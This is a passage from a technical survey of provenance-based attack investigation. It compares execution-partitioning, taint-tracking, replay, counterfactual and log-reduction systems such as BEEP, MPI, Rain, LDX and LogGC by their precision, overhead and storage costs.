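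Irshad and colleagues eventually reduced the extra running time to 18% and the extra storage to 10%. At first, Firefox reported every marked read and write to the audit service. The later version matches reads with writes internally and reports only the links it confirms, and when two units have many links it reports only the last. BEEP's own tests used Firefox 11 and a different benchmark, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that the 1.4% figure may not hold for a modern browser.

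### ProTracer: logging only what leaves a unit

BEEP reduces the graph but makes the log larger, since it stores every event that plain audit would and adds its own markers. *ProTracer* describes a system that keeps BEEP's units but stores far less. It uses taint tracking, which labels data from a source and follows the label wherever the data goes. Taint tracking usually follows every machine instruction and makes a program several times slower. ProTracer attaches labels only to whole units, files, connections and the few memory locations that BEEP marks.

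When a unit reads a file or receives network data, ProTracer adds a label for that source to the unit's set of labels, without writing to the log. A marked memory write copies the unit's set to that memory location, and a marked read adds the location's set to the reading unit's set. ProTracer writes a log entry only when the unit has an effect outside itself, such as writing a file, sending data or starting a process, and the entry includes the unit's labels at that moment. Each new unit's set starts with only the process's own label.

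For example, suppose a user clicks a link to a PDF, the browser downloads it and passes it to a PDF reader, and the user saves a copy. A simplified version of this produces 15 events. The browser's download unit picks up a label for the web session. It then writes a temporary file and sends a message to the PDF reader, and ProTracer makes an entry for each. The browser then deletes the temporary file. No other process has read it, so ProTracer removes the file's entry before it reaches the disk. The PDF reader receives the message in one unit and saves the copy in another, and a marked memory buffer carries the labels between them.

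Only two entries remain. One records that the browser sent a message based on data from the web session, and the other records that the reader wrote a file based on that message. An investigator can join them to trace the saved file back to the website.

In a one-day test that simulated five users with different habits, ProTracer stored about 13 MB per user, 1.28% of what BEEP stored. Over three months of simulated use, it stored 0.84 GB on a server and 2.32 GB on a desktop machine, while BEEP needed about 150 GB and 160 GB. ProTracer also replaces the standard audit service with its own lighter one, which slowed servers by less than 7% and the desktop programs tested by less than 3.5%.

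ProTracer doesn't make the links more accurate, though, and any mistake in the units carries over into the labels. In five staged attacks, it found the same sources and processes as BEEP. Its graphs had fewer nodes, 128 instead of 580 in one case, because it merges many intermediate steps into one. It listed more files in four of the five cases because, unlike BEEP, it records the libraries and settings that programs load at startup.

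If a unit reads a file and then neither writes nor sends anything, ProTracer usually keeps no record of the read, so someone who only looks at a confidential document may leave no trace. ProTracer also ignores writes to files that a program opens at startup and keeps open, such as Apache's access log. Every unit writes to that log, so recording these writes would link all requests, much as the log buffer does in memory. Ignoring them carries the same risk as Taser's white lists.

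### Where units fail

Some failures only make the graph larger. If a user installs a program that BEEP hasn't analyzed, BEEP treats each of its processes as a single unit and applies the conservative rule. It does the same for programs whose makers have scrambled the code, because it can't reliably insert markers into them. Malware is often scrambled this way, but *ProTracer* argues that this matters little because investigators want to see everything that malware did.

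A program with no event-handling loop also becomes one large unit. Even when a program has a loop, its iterations may not be separate jobs. *ProPatrol* (2018), which presents a competing method, describes BEEP as suited to programs whose iterations tend to be independent. Loops can also divide the work too finely. In a talk on building units from tasks such as browser tabs, Ma (2017) points out that mouse movements alone can create many units.

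A missed workflow dependency is more serious, because it removes a true link that the conservative rule would have kept. If the training runs never exercise some way of passing work between units, BEEP marks no instructions for it and the attack path breaks at that point. In bash, for example, BEEP marks no memory instructions, so it would probably miss a command planted in .bash_history.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the choice of training runs matters in five programs. For each program, they compared a full set of common uses with a random 30–50% of that set, and then with a random 30–50% of the smaller set. For Apache, the three sets were three days, one day and five hours of real web requests. With smaller sets, the share of the program's instructions that the training runs executed fell from 48.2% to 20.7% for Apache and from 27.4% to 11.1% for pine.

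BEEP found the same unit loops in every program with all three training sets. It also found the same memory instructions, except in vim, where the smaller sets led it to different instructions that accessed the same objects and worked equally well in the cases tried. This is good evidence that BEEP needs little training to find the main workflows. But the smaller sets were drawn from the full one, so the comparison can't reveal a workflow that was absent from the full set.

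Irshad and colleagues concluded that training runs left some dependencies undiscovered. Their system still uses sample runs to find the loops, but it finds the links between units by analyzing the program's code for data structures that several threads share, so finding them no longer depends on what a user happened to do during training. With this change, Firefox had to report so many accesses that the researchers redesigned the markers.

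An attacker with enough privileges can also interfere with the markers by replacing a marked program with an altered copy. BEEP should still record the original break-in accurately, since the program was intact until then, but the investigator can't trust anything logged afterward. The same is true if the attacker takes over the kernel. An ordinary user can send false markers from their own program, but the log identifies the process that sent each marker, so BEEP can recognize those from programs it never modified.

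An attacker may also take over a marked program without changing its file. In several of the exercises that Irshad and colleagues describe, a malicious web page hijacked Firefox by placing code in its memory, and that code ran inside the marked process. This kind of partitioning relies on each program to report its units truthfully, and Inam and colleagues warn that a compromised program can misreport them to confuse investigators.

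## Finding units from tasks, application logs and screens

BEEP's loop-based units suit a web server, where one pass through the main loop often handles one request. *MPI* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2017) argues that these units suit browsers, editors and file-sharing programs much less well.

For example, the main loop of Transmission, a BitTorrent client, waits one second and then updates the status of the downloads. Downloading a single file can take thousands of passes, so BEEP splits that job into thousands of units. Many of these units contain no system calls, only the markers that show where a unit begins and ends.

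Firefox also spreads each job across threads. To load a page, the main thread has one thread look up the site's address and another fetch the data, while others decode images, run scripts and draw animations. Each thread has its own loop and switches between work for different tabs. BEEP has to connect all these pieces of work, and missing one connection can cut a trace short. When the MPI researchers left the "Go back" button out of BEEP's training runs, a later trace stopped at a page where the user had repeatedly clicked links and gone back, so they had to add the button to the training.

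### Marking the task in the source code

Programs usually keep a data structure for each task, such as a tab in a browser or an open file in an editor. In MPI (multiple perspective attack investigation), a developer marks these structures in the source code, and the compiler then inserts the logging.

MPI's design copies how a kernel switches between processes. A kernel keeps a record of each process, a number that identifies it, and a variable that shows which process is running. MPI needs the same information about tasks, and the developer supplies it through four kinds of annotation.

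| Annotation | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A variable that changes when the program turns to another task | Vim's pointer to the current file |
| Identifier | A value that distinguishes one task from another | The file's full path in Vim |
| Channel | Memory through which one task passes data to another | Vim's internal clipboard |
| Delegator | A job that one thread hands to another | A queued network request in Firefox |

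Suppose tab 1 in Firefox needs to open a connection. While working on tab 1, the main thread creates a job for the network thread, and MPI records in a shared table that the job belongs to tab 1. When the network thread takes the job from its queue, the queue's length changes. The developer has marked this change as a sign that the thread may have switched tasks, so MPI looks up the job in the table and sets the network thread's current unit to tab 1. Whatever the thread does next counts as part of tab 1, until it takes a job that belongs to another tab.

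MPI keeps track of the current unit in memory. It writes a marker to the log only when the program makes a system call and the unit has changed since the last marker, so a unit without system calls leaves nothing in the log. MPI also doesn't need to track how threads share memory while they work on the same tab, because all that work is in one unit.

### One run, several perspectives

A developer can annotate several structures at once. An investigator can then divide the same run of Firefox by window, tab, website or page.

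Ma and colleagues demonstrate this with a watering hole attack, in which an attacker compromises a website that the intended victims often visit. A developer at a company searches Bing for a file-copying tool. He downloads one called fcopy and several torrent files from a forum, then opens the torrent files in Transmission to fetch tutorial videos. The forum has been compromised, and fcopy gives the attacker a remote shell. An administrator notices unusual network traffic and starts investigating from the fcopy file.

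A graph with each process as a single unit has more than 500 nodes, most of them attached to Firefox or Transmission. With loop-based units, the administrator can trace fcopy back to the forum and the search page. But when she traces forward from the search page to find out what else the developer obtained, the graph grows to thousands of nodes for five minutes of browsing in 11 tabs.

Dividing MPI's graph by tab shows which tab led to which, and which torrent file came from each forum tab. Dividing it by website instead merges all the forum tabs into one node. The administrator can then see that fcopy and the torrent files came from the same compromised site, so she should check the videos too.

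In another test, an administrator accidentally gives many users of a file-transfer server access to classified files. BEEP treats each command as a unit, so its graph of what they downloaded has 962 nodes. MPI's graph has 224 nodes when each connection is a unit and 78 when each user is. Dividing by user also groups together everything a user downloaded from different network addresses.

The researchers built these cases to show MPI's strengths. In 13 attacks taken from earlier research, MPI's graphs had on average 92% as many nodes and 83% as many edges as the loop-based graphs. So the choice of unit makes little difference to the final graph when an attack follows a simple path.

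The choice of units can determine whether the graph contains the attack. In one test, somebody leaked a design for an unreleased computer game. BEEP's graph had 1,832 nodes but missed the leak, because the training runs hadn't covered some of the editing actions in the drawing program. MPI, with one unit per image file, produced a 152-node graph showing that somebody had opened an old version of the design, saved it under another name and emailed it out in an archive.

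Larger units have a cost. Take the earlier process with 225 rounds, in which each output depends only on the input just before it. If each unit contains m rounds, the conservative rule gives

225(m + 1)/2

candidate pairs. With one round per unit, there are 225 pairs, all true. With 15 rounds per unit there are 1,800, and with the whole run as one unit there are 25,425. A browser tab that stays open all day while its user visits dozens of sites is a large unit of this kind. MPI is looser still, because once any event in a unit connects to the attack, it adds all the unit's events to the graph.

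An investigator can avoid this by choosing a smaller unit, such as a page, if the developer has annotated it. But smaller units require more markers. In Firefox and Apache, the smallest units tested added two to three times as much to the log as the largest.

### How much work the annotations take

The table shows the effort of annotating five programs for two or three perspectives each. The last two columns show how much BEEP and MPI added to the standard Linux audit log, with MPI using only one perspective.

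| Program | Lines of code | Annotations | Places where the compiler adds logging | Log growth, BEEP | Log growth, MPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 8,073,181 | 36 | 6,867 | 42.16% | 18.20% |
| Vim | 313,283 | 8 | 878 | 2.23% | 0.13% |
| Apache | 168,801 | 5 | 2,437 | 15.38% | 5.37% |
| Transmission | 111,903 | 7 | 66 | 18.41% | 0.12% |
| w3m | 67,291 | 5 | 3,718 | 38.74% | 24.67% |

MPI needs few annotations, but a developer has to find the right data structures to annotate among thousands. MPI includes a tool that suggests candidates. To find the structure for a Firefox tab, the developer runs the browser once with one tab and once with two, and the tool looks for structures whose number doubles. The developer repeats this with different content, such as an online drive and a local file, so the tool can discard structures that depend on the content and rank the rest.

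The researchers annotated 52 structures in 20 programs. The tool had ranked 42 of them first, eight second and two third. With its help, they took between minutes and hours to choose the annotations.

*autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) automates more of this search. It compares recorded runs to find the functions involved in a task, analyzes those functions for variables that could mark a switch, and uses rules of thumb to shorten the list. It found every place that needed an annotation and took 16 seconds for most programs. Its average precision was 72.5%, so more than a quarter of its suggestions were unnecessary. It concentrates on the basic annotations, so a person would still have to mark the jobs that pass between threads.

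Both systems need the source code. Without it, MPI treats the whole process as one unit, which brings back the dependency explosion in any long-running closed-source program.

### Units from patterns of calls

Many companies can't modify the programs they run, because they lack the source code or would be responsible for anything the changes broke. Several methods therefore look for units in records that unmodified programs already produce. Inam and colleagues point out that application-level monitoring usually depends on assumptions about the program, such as that it writes log messages.

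*Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free Security Audit Logging for Windows* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2015) recovers loop passes from Event Tracing for Windows, a logging service built into the operating system. The service can record a stack trace with each event, listing the function calls in progress at that moment. Events from inside the main loop all have the function containing that loop near the start of their lists, so the method identifies the function by finding the opening sequence that the lists share.

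It then analyzes the function's machine code to work out which sequences of calls a single pass can make. In a simple file server, for example, a download consists of these steps:

read command → open file → (read part of file → send part)* → close file

The asterisk means the steps in parentheses can repeat. A new unit begins when the log records the server closing a file and then reading a new command. If the log fits the pattern in more than one way, the method uses the longest match.

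In one test, an employee copied secret text from one editor into another and published it on a web page. The method reduced the graph from 10,222 nodes to 11 and kept the full attack path. Windows doesn't log copying and pasting, so the researchers had to intercept the system's clipboard functions to capture that step.

The method works less well on programs whose machine code is hard to analyze, such as those that unpack or modify their own code as they run. It can sometimes build a pattern for these programs from the logs alone, but otherwise it treats the whole run as one unit. Even when the method succeeds, its units are still passes through a loop, so it can divide a task as finely as BEEP does.

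*ProPatrol* tries to find larger units, such as a website, an email or a chat, using only system calls. Its designers perform an action, such as opening an email, many times and extract the longest sequence of calls that appears in every recording. When this sequence appears in a log, ProPatrol starts a new unit or returns to an earlier one, and assigns the calls that follow to that unit until the next switch.

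ProPatrol uses a simple rule for each of the three programs tested. The email client Thunderbird keeps all messages in one file, so the position at which it reads the file shows which email the user opened. The chat program Pidgin has a separate file for each conversation. Chrome normally runs each website in its own process, but a central process handles files and network connections for all of them. ProPatrol assigns the central process's actions to whichever website process last exchanged a message with it.

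ProPatrol found the correct source in all five attacks that its designers staged on these programs. But its rules allow only one active unit at a time. If two websites in Chrome are busy at once, a message from the second could arrive before the central process has finished work for the first, and ProPatrol would then attribute activity to the wrong site. Firefox's connections overlapped similarly in BEEP's phishing case, so the problem may be common. ProPatrol also can't divide a program into units if its actions leave no repeatable sequence of calls.

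### Units from log messages

A web server usually writes a line to its log for each request, and a database can do the same for each query. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) uses these lines to divide the system-call log.

OmegaLog first searches each compiled program for the text of its log messages and works out the orders in which the program can print them. While the program runs, an addition to the kernel labels each message with the process, the thread and the time. During an investigation, OmegaLog matches the messages to these orders and ends a unit when it reaches the last message of a loop iteration.

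Cutting the log at every message would sometimes lose evidence. For example, the database server Redis accepts a connection, logs it, handles the request, and then logs that the client has disconnected. A unit running from the first message to the second would omit the system call that accepted the connection. OmegaLog therefore checks which calls fall outside the messages, and in Redis it cuts only at the second message.

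Hassan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an attack on an online shop. The attacker obtains the administrator's password by entering a database command into a web form. The PostgreSQL database log contains the command but doesn't identify who sent it. The web server's log doesn't contain the command because it omits the contents of submitted forms. The system-call graph connects the database to thousands of requests.

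OmegaLog matches the logged command to one unit in PostgreSQL and follows that unit back through the web server to HAProxy, the program that distributes incoming requests. The graph shows the attacker's network address and the vulnerable page. It also includes the command, which a graph of system calls alone would lack.

The method depends on what developers chose to log. Hassan and colleagues examined 79 long-running Linux programs and found useful messages in the main loops of 64. In 17 of these, the messages appear only at the "debug" level, which is meant for diagnosing faults, so an administrator has to turn it on before an attack. Desktop programs did much worse, with 12 of the 17 audio and video players, PDF readers and image tools logging nothing useful. None of the PDF readers recorded that the user had opened a file.

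OmegaLog can also miss existing log messages. It recovered at least 91% of them in 14 of the 18 programs tested, but only 64% in PostgreSQL and 31% in the download tool wget. Both pass messages through a translation library that the analysis couldn't follow. OmegaLog can skip over some gaps by looking for a later message in the expected order.

Hassan and colleagues leave out programs with graphical interfaces, partly because these often start a job and handle the result later. But a later method has divided Firefox, Chromium and OpenOffice into tasks by combining application logs with audit logs, without modifying the programs.

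### Units from events on the screen

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *UIScope*, take their boundaries from what the user does on the screen. Windows has an accessibility service that tells screen readers which buttons, links and text are on display and which of them the user selects. UIScope records this information alongside the system events and combines the two with two rules:

- A system event belongs to the most recent interface event in the same program.
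- Later activity on a connection or file belongs to the interface event that was current when the program opened it.

In their main example, an office clerk called Bob starts downloading a program in Chrome. While he waits, he opens a phishing email that promises a free iPad and clicks its link. The malicious page has an invisible bank-transfer button on top of a button labeled "Get iPad". Bob is logged in to his company's bank account, so when he tries to click "Get iPad", he sends money to the attacker.

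The first rule links the bank connection to the click on the hidden button. The second attributes data from Bob's download, which is still running after that click, to whatever Bob was doing when the download began. If UIScope went by time alone, it would attribute the data that arrives after the click to the malicious page.

The graph also shows that the two buttons were in the same place, so the investigator can tell that Bob was tricked into making the transfer. A system-call graph would show only that Chrome contacted the bank. However, the extra detail raises a privacy problem because UIScope records text from the screen, including the bank account balance in this example.

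Yang and colleagues tested the rules on 12 programs that do little in the background, such as text editors and PDF readers. The timing rule alone assigned 97.41% of system events to the correct interface event, and both rules together assigned 99.97%. Chrome was harder because web pages stay active after the user has moved on. The rules assigned 94–96% of events correctly with ten websites open and 87–92% with 30 open.

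Yang and colleagues argue that UIScope's errors are not serious because a false link only leaves an unnecessary node in the graph. But if UIScope assigns an event to the wrong page, the event is also missing from the right one, so a backward trace can lead to the wrong source. An attacker could cause this by having a page wait before it opens a connection. Yang and colleagues consider such delays impractical in phishing attacks, although a phishing link can lead to a page that uses a timer.

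### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Unit | Added running time | Where it works poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI | Source code and annotations | A task the developer chooses | Under 1% in most programs | Closed-source programs |
| Windows trace models | Stack traces and the compiled program | A pass through the main loop | Under 1% on ordinary machines, up to 18% under heavy load | Programs that unpack or modify their own code |
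| ProPatrol | System calls and recordings of typical actions | A website, email or chat | Under 2% | Programs without a repeatable sequence of calls |
| OmegaLog | The compiled program and its log messages | A logged task, such as a request | 4% on average | Desktop programs that log little |
| UIScope | Accessibility events and Windows event traces | The activity that follows a user's action | Under 1% in 13 of 14 programs | Programs with much background activity |

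The running times have different baselines because the figures for MPI, OmegaLog and UIScope exclude the overhead of the system logging they rely on, while the figures for the other two measure the overhead of the logging itself.

An organization with a mix of programs would probably need more than one method. OmegaLog suits servers, most of which log their requests, while UIScope suits desktop programs, which often log nothing useful but respond to clicks. UIScope treats a program without a graphical interface as a single unit, so it would not reduce dependency explosion on a server.

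## Tracing data inside a process

Even with units of work, the graph links each output to every earlier input in the same unit. Taint tracking at the level of machine instructions can remove the false links that remain. It labels each byte a program reads with the file or connection it came from, whereas ProTracer labels whole units. The tracker updates the labels after every instruction, so when the program writes a byte, the byte's labels show which inputs it came from.

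### Labels in a five-line program

Suppose a program reads the number 4 from file A and the number 10 from file B. The table shows the labels after each line under two sets of rules.

| Line | Program | Following copied data only | Following branches too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a from file A and b from file B | a: A; b: B | a: A; b: B |
| 2 | x = a + 1 | x: A | x: A |
| 3 | y = 0 | y: none | y: none |
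| 4 | If b = 10, set y = 1 | y: none | y: B |
| 5 | Write x to file X and y to file Y | X: A; Y: none | X: A; Y: B |

A system-call log would show two reads followed by two writes, so the conservative rule would draw four links. Only the links from A to X and from B to Y are true. A tracker that follows copied data finds the link from A to X and removes both false links. But it misses the link from B to Y, because the 1 in line 4 comes from the program's own code. Anyone who opens Y can still tell that b was 10. Researchers call a missed influence like this **under-tainting**.

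The tracker can fix this by giving y the labels of the condition in line 4, as the last column shows. But suppose the program also began by checking b and stopping if it was zero. Every later line would then run only because b passed the check, so x would get B's label as well, even though file X would contain 5 for any nonzero b. This is **over-tainting**, in which labels spread to data that the source didn't influence in any useful sense. Long-running programs make many such checks, and following all of them can bring back much of the dependency explosion.

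Following branches can also miss a true influence. Suppose line 4 set y to 1 whenever b was *not* 10. If b were 10, the program would skip the assignment and y would stay at 0 with no label, although that 0 shows that b was 10.

*LDX*, by Kwon, Kim and colleagues, cites measurements of this trade-off by Bao and colleagues from 2010. Here, an influence is strong if any change to the input would change the output, and weak if many input values would give the same output. In those measurements, trackers that ignored branches missed 80% of strong influences. Trackers that followed every branch caught them all, but 45% of the influences they reported were weak.

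Under-tainting can hide the most important link in an investigation. In *MCI*, Kwon, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe a manager who copies lines from a confidential file in the text editor Vim, pastes them into a file encrypted with gpg and sends that file out of the company. They ran the taint tracker TaintGrind on this case, and it failed to connect the confidential file to the leak. The encryption code uses each piece of text to pick a number from a table, and TaintGrind drops the label at that step because the number comes from the table. Most taint trackers ignore table lookups to avoid over-tainting.

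### Recording now and tracking later

Instruction-level tracking is too slow to leave running on a machine in everyday use. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2017) report slowdowns of 4 to 20 times for earlier systems. While the machine is in use, their system, Rain, only records programs. It does the tracking later by replaying the recorded programs on another computer.

A program runs the same instructions again if it receives the same inputs in the same order. Rain therefore records whatever could differ between runs, including data from files and the network, random numbers, clock readings and the order in which threads ran.

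Tracking every recorded process would take too long even on a separate computer, so Rain narrows the search first:

1. An investigator picks a suspicious starting point, such as a file that someone has altered or a site known to be malicious.
2. Rain traces backward or forward from it through the ordinary system-call graph.
3. Within each process it reaches, Rain keeps only pairs in which the input came before the output.
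4. Rain replays the remaining processes with taint tracking, starting with the one nearest the suspicious point, and continues only along links that the tracking confirms.

In one example, a malicious Firefox add-on sends data to an attacker's site. Firefox had read two files beforehand, report.doc and errors.zip. Rain replays Firefox and finds that only errors.zip reached the site. It then replays the compression program that made errors.zip and finds that only one of its two input files, loss.csv, went into the archive. Rain doesn't need to replay the text editor that wrote report.doc, because the editor opened a confidential file only after saving the report.

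Ji and colleagues tested Rain with 15 queries about five staged attacks. Under the conservative rule, 29% to 91% of the links were false. Rain removed all the false links in 13 queries, but in the other two, 13% and 23% of the links were still false. Both queries concerned a program that read the machine's network settings and used them to choose which neighboring computers to scan. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to over-tainting through branches. They give no rate for missed links, so the tests provide little evidence about under-tainting.

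Rain replayed 82 of 1,408 groups of processes for the five queries that asked how two points were connected. Each query took between 6 and 51 minutes, with replays running in parallel.

Replay still works when a web page hijacks Firefox and makes its unit markers unreliable, because Rain replays the instructions that ran, including the attacker's. As with BEEP, investigators can't trust anything Rain records after an attacker takes over the kernel.

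### Reconstructing data flow from a processor trace

Many Intel processors can record the path a program takes through its code. The processor records whether the program took each conditional branch, and the destination address of each jump whose destination varies. An investigator with a copy of the program's code can then work out every instruction that ran. *PalanTír* (Zeng, Zhang and Liang, 2022) uses this record to track data without replaying the program.

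The trace records which instructions ran but not the values they handled, so PalanTír analyzes each program in advance to work out how labels would move. It divides the code into basic blocks, stretches of instructions with no branches inside them, and writes a short summary for each. For example, a summary might record that one register ends the block with the labels that two others had at the start. During an investigation, PalanTír looks up the summaries in the order the blocks ran instead of working through each instruction again.

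PalanTír also ignores functions that can't carry data between an input call and an output call. Across 15 Linux programs, this reduced the code it had to summarize by 85% on average. Summarizing a program took between a few seconds and almost an hour, and has to be repeated only when the program changes.

In the main test case, an administrator downloads software with wget, and one of the sources has planted a malicious installation script. The script copies a secret file to the company's web server, and a visitor to the server later receives it. In the ordinary graph, any of 101 network requests could be the script's origin. PalanTír identifies the right request and the visitor who received the file.

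In four simulated attacks involving seven programs, PalanTír found every true source and effect and reported no false ones. Zeng and colleagues compared it with the tracking engine of RTAG, which extends replay-based tracking to attacks across several machines. Ji, Lee and colleagues describe RTAG in *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking*. The two were equally accurate, but PalanTír took 77% to 96% less time. Its slowest case took 18 seconds, compared with almost four minutes for RTAG's engine.

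The evaluation covers only four attacks, and PalanTír takes shortcuts that could miss links in other cases. To keep the advance analysis manageable, it limits how far it follows chains of pointers and function calls, and it goes through each loop only twice. It has no summaries for code generated while a program runs, such as the code browsers produce from scripts on web pages. Zeng and colleagues also say that it can't handle programs with a graphical interface, in which they include Vim. The phishing and insider cases that motivated execution partitioning took place largely in such programs.

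### Changing an input and comparing the outputs

LDX avoids the problem of how to spread labels by testing for influence directly. It runs two copies of a program side by side, changes an input in one, and checks whether the outputs differ. This test follows the counterfactual definition of causation, in which one event depends on another if it wouldn't have happened without the other.

In the five-line program, LDX might change b from 10 to 11. File Y would then contain 0 instead of 1, while file X would still contain 5. Y therefore depends on B, even though no data passed from B to Y. LDX would also find the influence in the version where the program skips the assignment, although both kinds of taint tracking miss it there.

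Two runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the changed input, such as the time of day. LDX therefore gives the second copy the results of the first copy's system calls wherever it can. This becomes difficult when the change sends the copies down different branches, because they then make different calls.

LDX keeps the two copies aligned with a counter that normally rises by one at each system call. If one branch makes four calls and the other makes two, LDX adds two more to the counter on the shorter branch. Both copies then have the same count when the branches rejoin, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The researchers could construct a harmless change for 12 programs. TightLip, an earlier system without this alignment, raised false alarms in all 12, while LDX raised none.

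Kwon and colleagues also compared LDX with two taint trackers on 22 programs. LDX found 340 affected outputs or other sensitive points, while TaintGrind found 107 and libdft found 68. They checked all 340 and found no false links. In one case, changing a setting in source code changed which sections the gcc compiler included in its output. Both trackers missed this because gcc compares the setting with zero and acts on the result.

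If only the input differs between the runs and an output changes, the output depended on the input in that run, though the program may not have copied any of the input into it. LDX changes all the inputs under test at once, so the investigator has to test them separately to find which one caused the change. An output can also change for other reasons. For example, a video encoder prints its processing speed, which varies from run to run however carefully LDX aligns the copies.

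An unchanged output does not prove that the input had no influence. Suppose line 4 set y to 1 for any positive b. Changing b from 10 to 11 would leave file Y the same, but changing it to −5 would not. LDX changes values by one. Kwon and colleagues prove that this is enough to detect any strong influence, but it can miss weak ones. They argue that weak influences matter little because an attacker can hardly exploit them. That is reasonable for leaked secrets, since the output reveals little about the input, but less convincing for an investigator who wants to know what caused some damage. For example, if a program deletes its logs whenever a certain file contains any text, the file causes the deletion, but changing one letter in it would not change the result.

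LDX can also miss a dependency when either of two inputs is enough to produce the same output. If a program sends an alert when either of two files contains a certain word, and both do, changing one file won't stop the alert. Some effects, such as how long the program took to respond, never appear in the outputs that LDX compares.

### Matching test results to ordinary logs

LDX has to be running when the attack happens. MCI instead runs LDX in advance, on a forensic expert's computer, and uses the results to interpret ordinary logs from the victim's machine.

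The expert runs each program through typical tasks, such as opening a file or sending an email. For each task, MCI records which system calls depend on which others and replaces the specific files and connections with placeholders. For a program that encrypts incoming messages and saves them, the resulting model might be "read from connection 1, then write to file 2", with a link between the two. MCI adds the link wherever the log contains a matching sequence.

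A log with many reads and writes could match this model in many ways. MCI first looks for the calls that the model requires to involve the same file or connection, since the log shows directly which calls do. It then searches for the remaining calls only between those matches.

In the leak example, the manager opened three confidential files in Vim, copied text from the second, then copied text from the third and pasted only that. The conservative rule links all three files to the leak. BEEP links the second and third, because both copied passages went through the same area of memory. MCI links only the third, because Vim makes a different sequence of system calls for copying and pasting than for copying alone.

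Kwon and colleagues tested MCI on a week of activity containing 3.7 billion events. It made no measurable errors for 12 of 16 programs. The highest rate of false links was 8.3%, for Firefox, where page content generated calls that resembled the browser's own. The highest rate of missed links was 5.2%, for the file-sharing program Transmission, whose threads coordinate through memory. For 100 randomly chosen files and connections, 0.1% of MCI's links were false, compared with 12.8% of BEEP's. Kwon and colleagues used LDX's output as the reference for these comparisons, so the results can't reveal influences that LDX misses. The comparisons may also favor MCI, since its models come from LDX.

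### Precision, overhead and preparation

| System | What has to be ready before the attack | Added running time | Storage or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | A kernel module and a modified C library that record every process | 3.2% on a processor benchmark, 5.4% on a multi-core one | 2.5–4 GB a day |
| PalanTír | Processor tracing, a kernel module and the audit service | 4.5% on a processor benchmark, 3.7% on ordinary programs | 98–112 GB of traces a day, plus the audit log |
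| LDX | Programs compiled from source with LDX, and a spare processor | 6.1% | Up to twice the memory |
| MCI | The audit service | None beyond the audit service | The audit log, about 105 GB a day uncompressed in the test |

Overhead was sometimes much higher than the averages. Rain's reached 50% when programs used files or the network heavily, and PalanTír's reached 28% on one benchmark. The running times for PalanTír and MCI exclude the overhead of the audit service.

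Storage matters most when an attack goes unnoticed for a long time. Zeng and colleagues mention the SolarWinds intrusion, which went undetected for more than nine months. At the rates in the table, nine months of Rain's recordings would take up about 1 TB, and PalanTír's traces 27–30 TB. Zeng and colleagues suggest deleting the traces after analysis, but someone would then have to analyze all of them routinely, before knowing whether an attack had happened. An administrator can reduce the volume by tracing only selected programs, but might leave out the one the attacker uses.

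Rain's recordings are the most flexible evidence because they preserve the inputs. An investigator can replay the same process with and without tracking branches, or test a suspicion that nobody had when the recording was made. Investigators can also combine replay with counterfactual tests. Kwon and colleagues did this to get the correct answers for MCI's week-long test, although some replays may have differed from the original runs.

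MCI requires the least from the victim's machine, but it leaves much of the work to the investigation. Building one model took about four minutes of computer time on average, and matching the week's log took four days. MCI also depends on programs behaving as they did in the expert's tests. A hijacked browser may make calls that match none of the models or match the wrong one, whereas Rain could replay what the browser did.

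## Shrinking the log and what is lost

Log reduction removes or merges logged events and is meant to save space without changing the answers to investigators' queries. If it succeeds completely, every trace stays the same, including its false dependencies. In *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (2016), Xu, Wu and colleagues tested a rule that cut their logs by 56% on average. They traced ten test activities backward, four of them attacks, before and after applying the rule. Each graph had the same number of connections both times, with 432 in the largest.

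Some rules do remove false links. Xu and colleagues also delete events on files under /proc, a Linux directory that exposes kernel information, because these files, like /dev/null, are unlikely to carry data from one process to another. But most of the reduction comes from deleting repeated events, which leaves the links in place.

### Why old logs disappear

The average desktop computer that Xu and colleagues monitored produced more than a million events a day, and a server could produce 10 to 100 times as many. They estimate that a bank with 200,000 computers would produce 17 petabytes of logs in half a year at 0.5 GB per computer per day, or 70 petabytes in a full year at 1 GB. Li and colleagues give 70 petabytes for a bank with 20,000 computers, which is probably the same estimate with a zero missing from the number of computers. If so, the yearly total per computer is about 350 GB, not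 3.5 TB.

Many organizations won't pay to keep this much data. Inam and colleagues report that commercial products often overwrite the oldest logs after a few months, and sometimes after a few days. Xu and colleagues cite an industry report that intrusions in 2014 went unnoticed for 188 days on average. By the time someone investigates, the record of the break-in may be gone, so a log that omits some events but reaches back to the break-in can be more useful than a complete log of only recent events.

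Removing events early also saves work. Ma, Zhai and colleagues put a cache in the kernel that catches redundant events before they reach the log (*Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*).

### Eleven events

Suppose a shell starts two programs, P and Q, which produce the events below. The two font files and file A already exist, and nothing changes them. P reads both font files every time it starts.

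| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | P reads font-01.dat |
| 2 | P reads font-02.dat |
| 3 | P reads A |
| 4 | P reads A |
| 5 | P writes B |
| 6 | P reads A |
| 7 | P writes B |
| 8 | P writes temporary file T |
| 9 | P deletes T |
| 10 | Q reads A |
| 11 | Q writes B |

**Dead files.** *LogGC* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) proposed dropping events on objects that no longer exist and had no lasting effect. P deleted T before any other process accessed it, so LogGC removes events 8 and 9. If Q had read T before the deletion, LogGC would have kept both events, because T could have carried an attack from P to Q.

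The original LogGC also removed events on closed network connections. Inam and colleagues warn that this could destroy evidence that an intruder sent data out.

**Files read together.** At startup, programs often load dozens of files that nobody ever changes. *Node-Merge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) learns which files a program always loads together and replaces each group with one node. Here the two font files become one node, and events 1 and 2 become one read. According to the abstract reproduced by CPS-VO, an online research archive, this needed up to 75.7 times less storage than the raw data. That figure is the best case among several workloads.

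**Repeats with nothing in between.** The rule that left Xu and colleagues' ten graphs unchanged is causality-preserving reduction, or CPR. It merges two events of the same type between the same two objects if:

- the object that the data came from received nothing new between the ends of the two events, and
- the object that the data went to sent nothing out between their starts.

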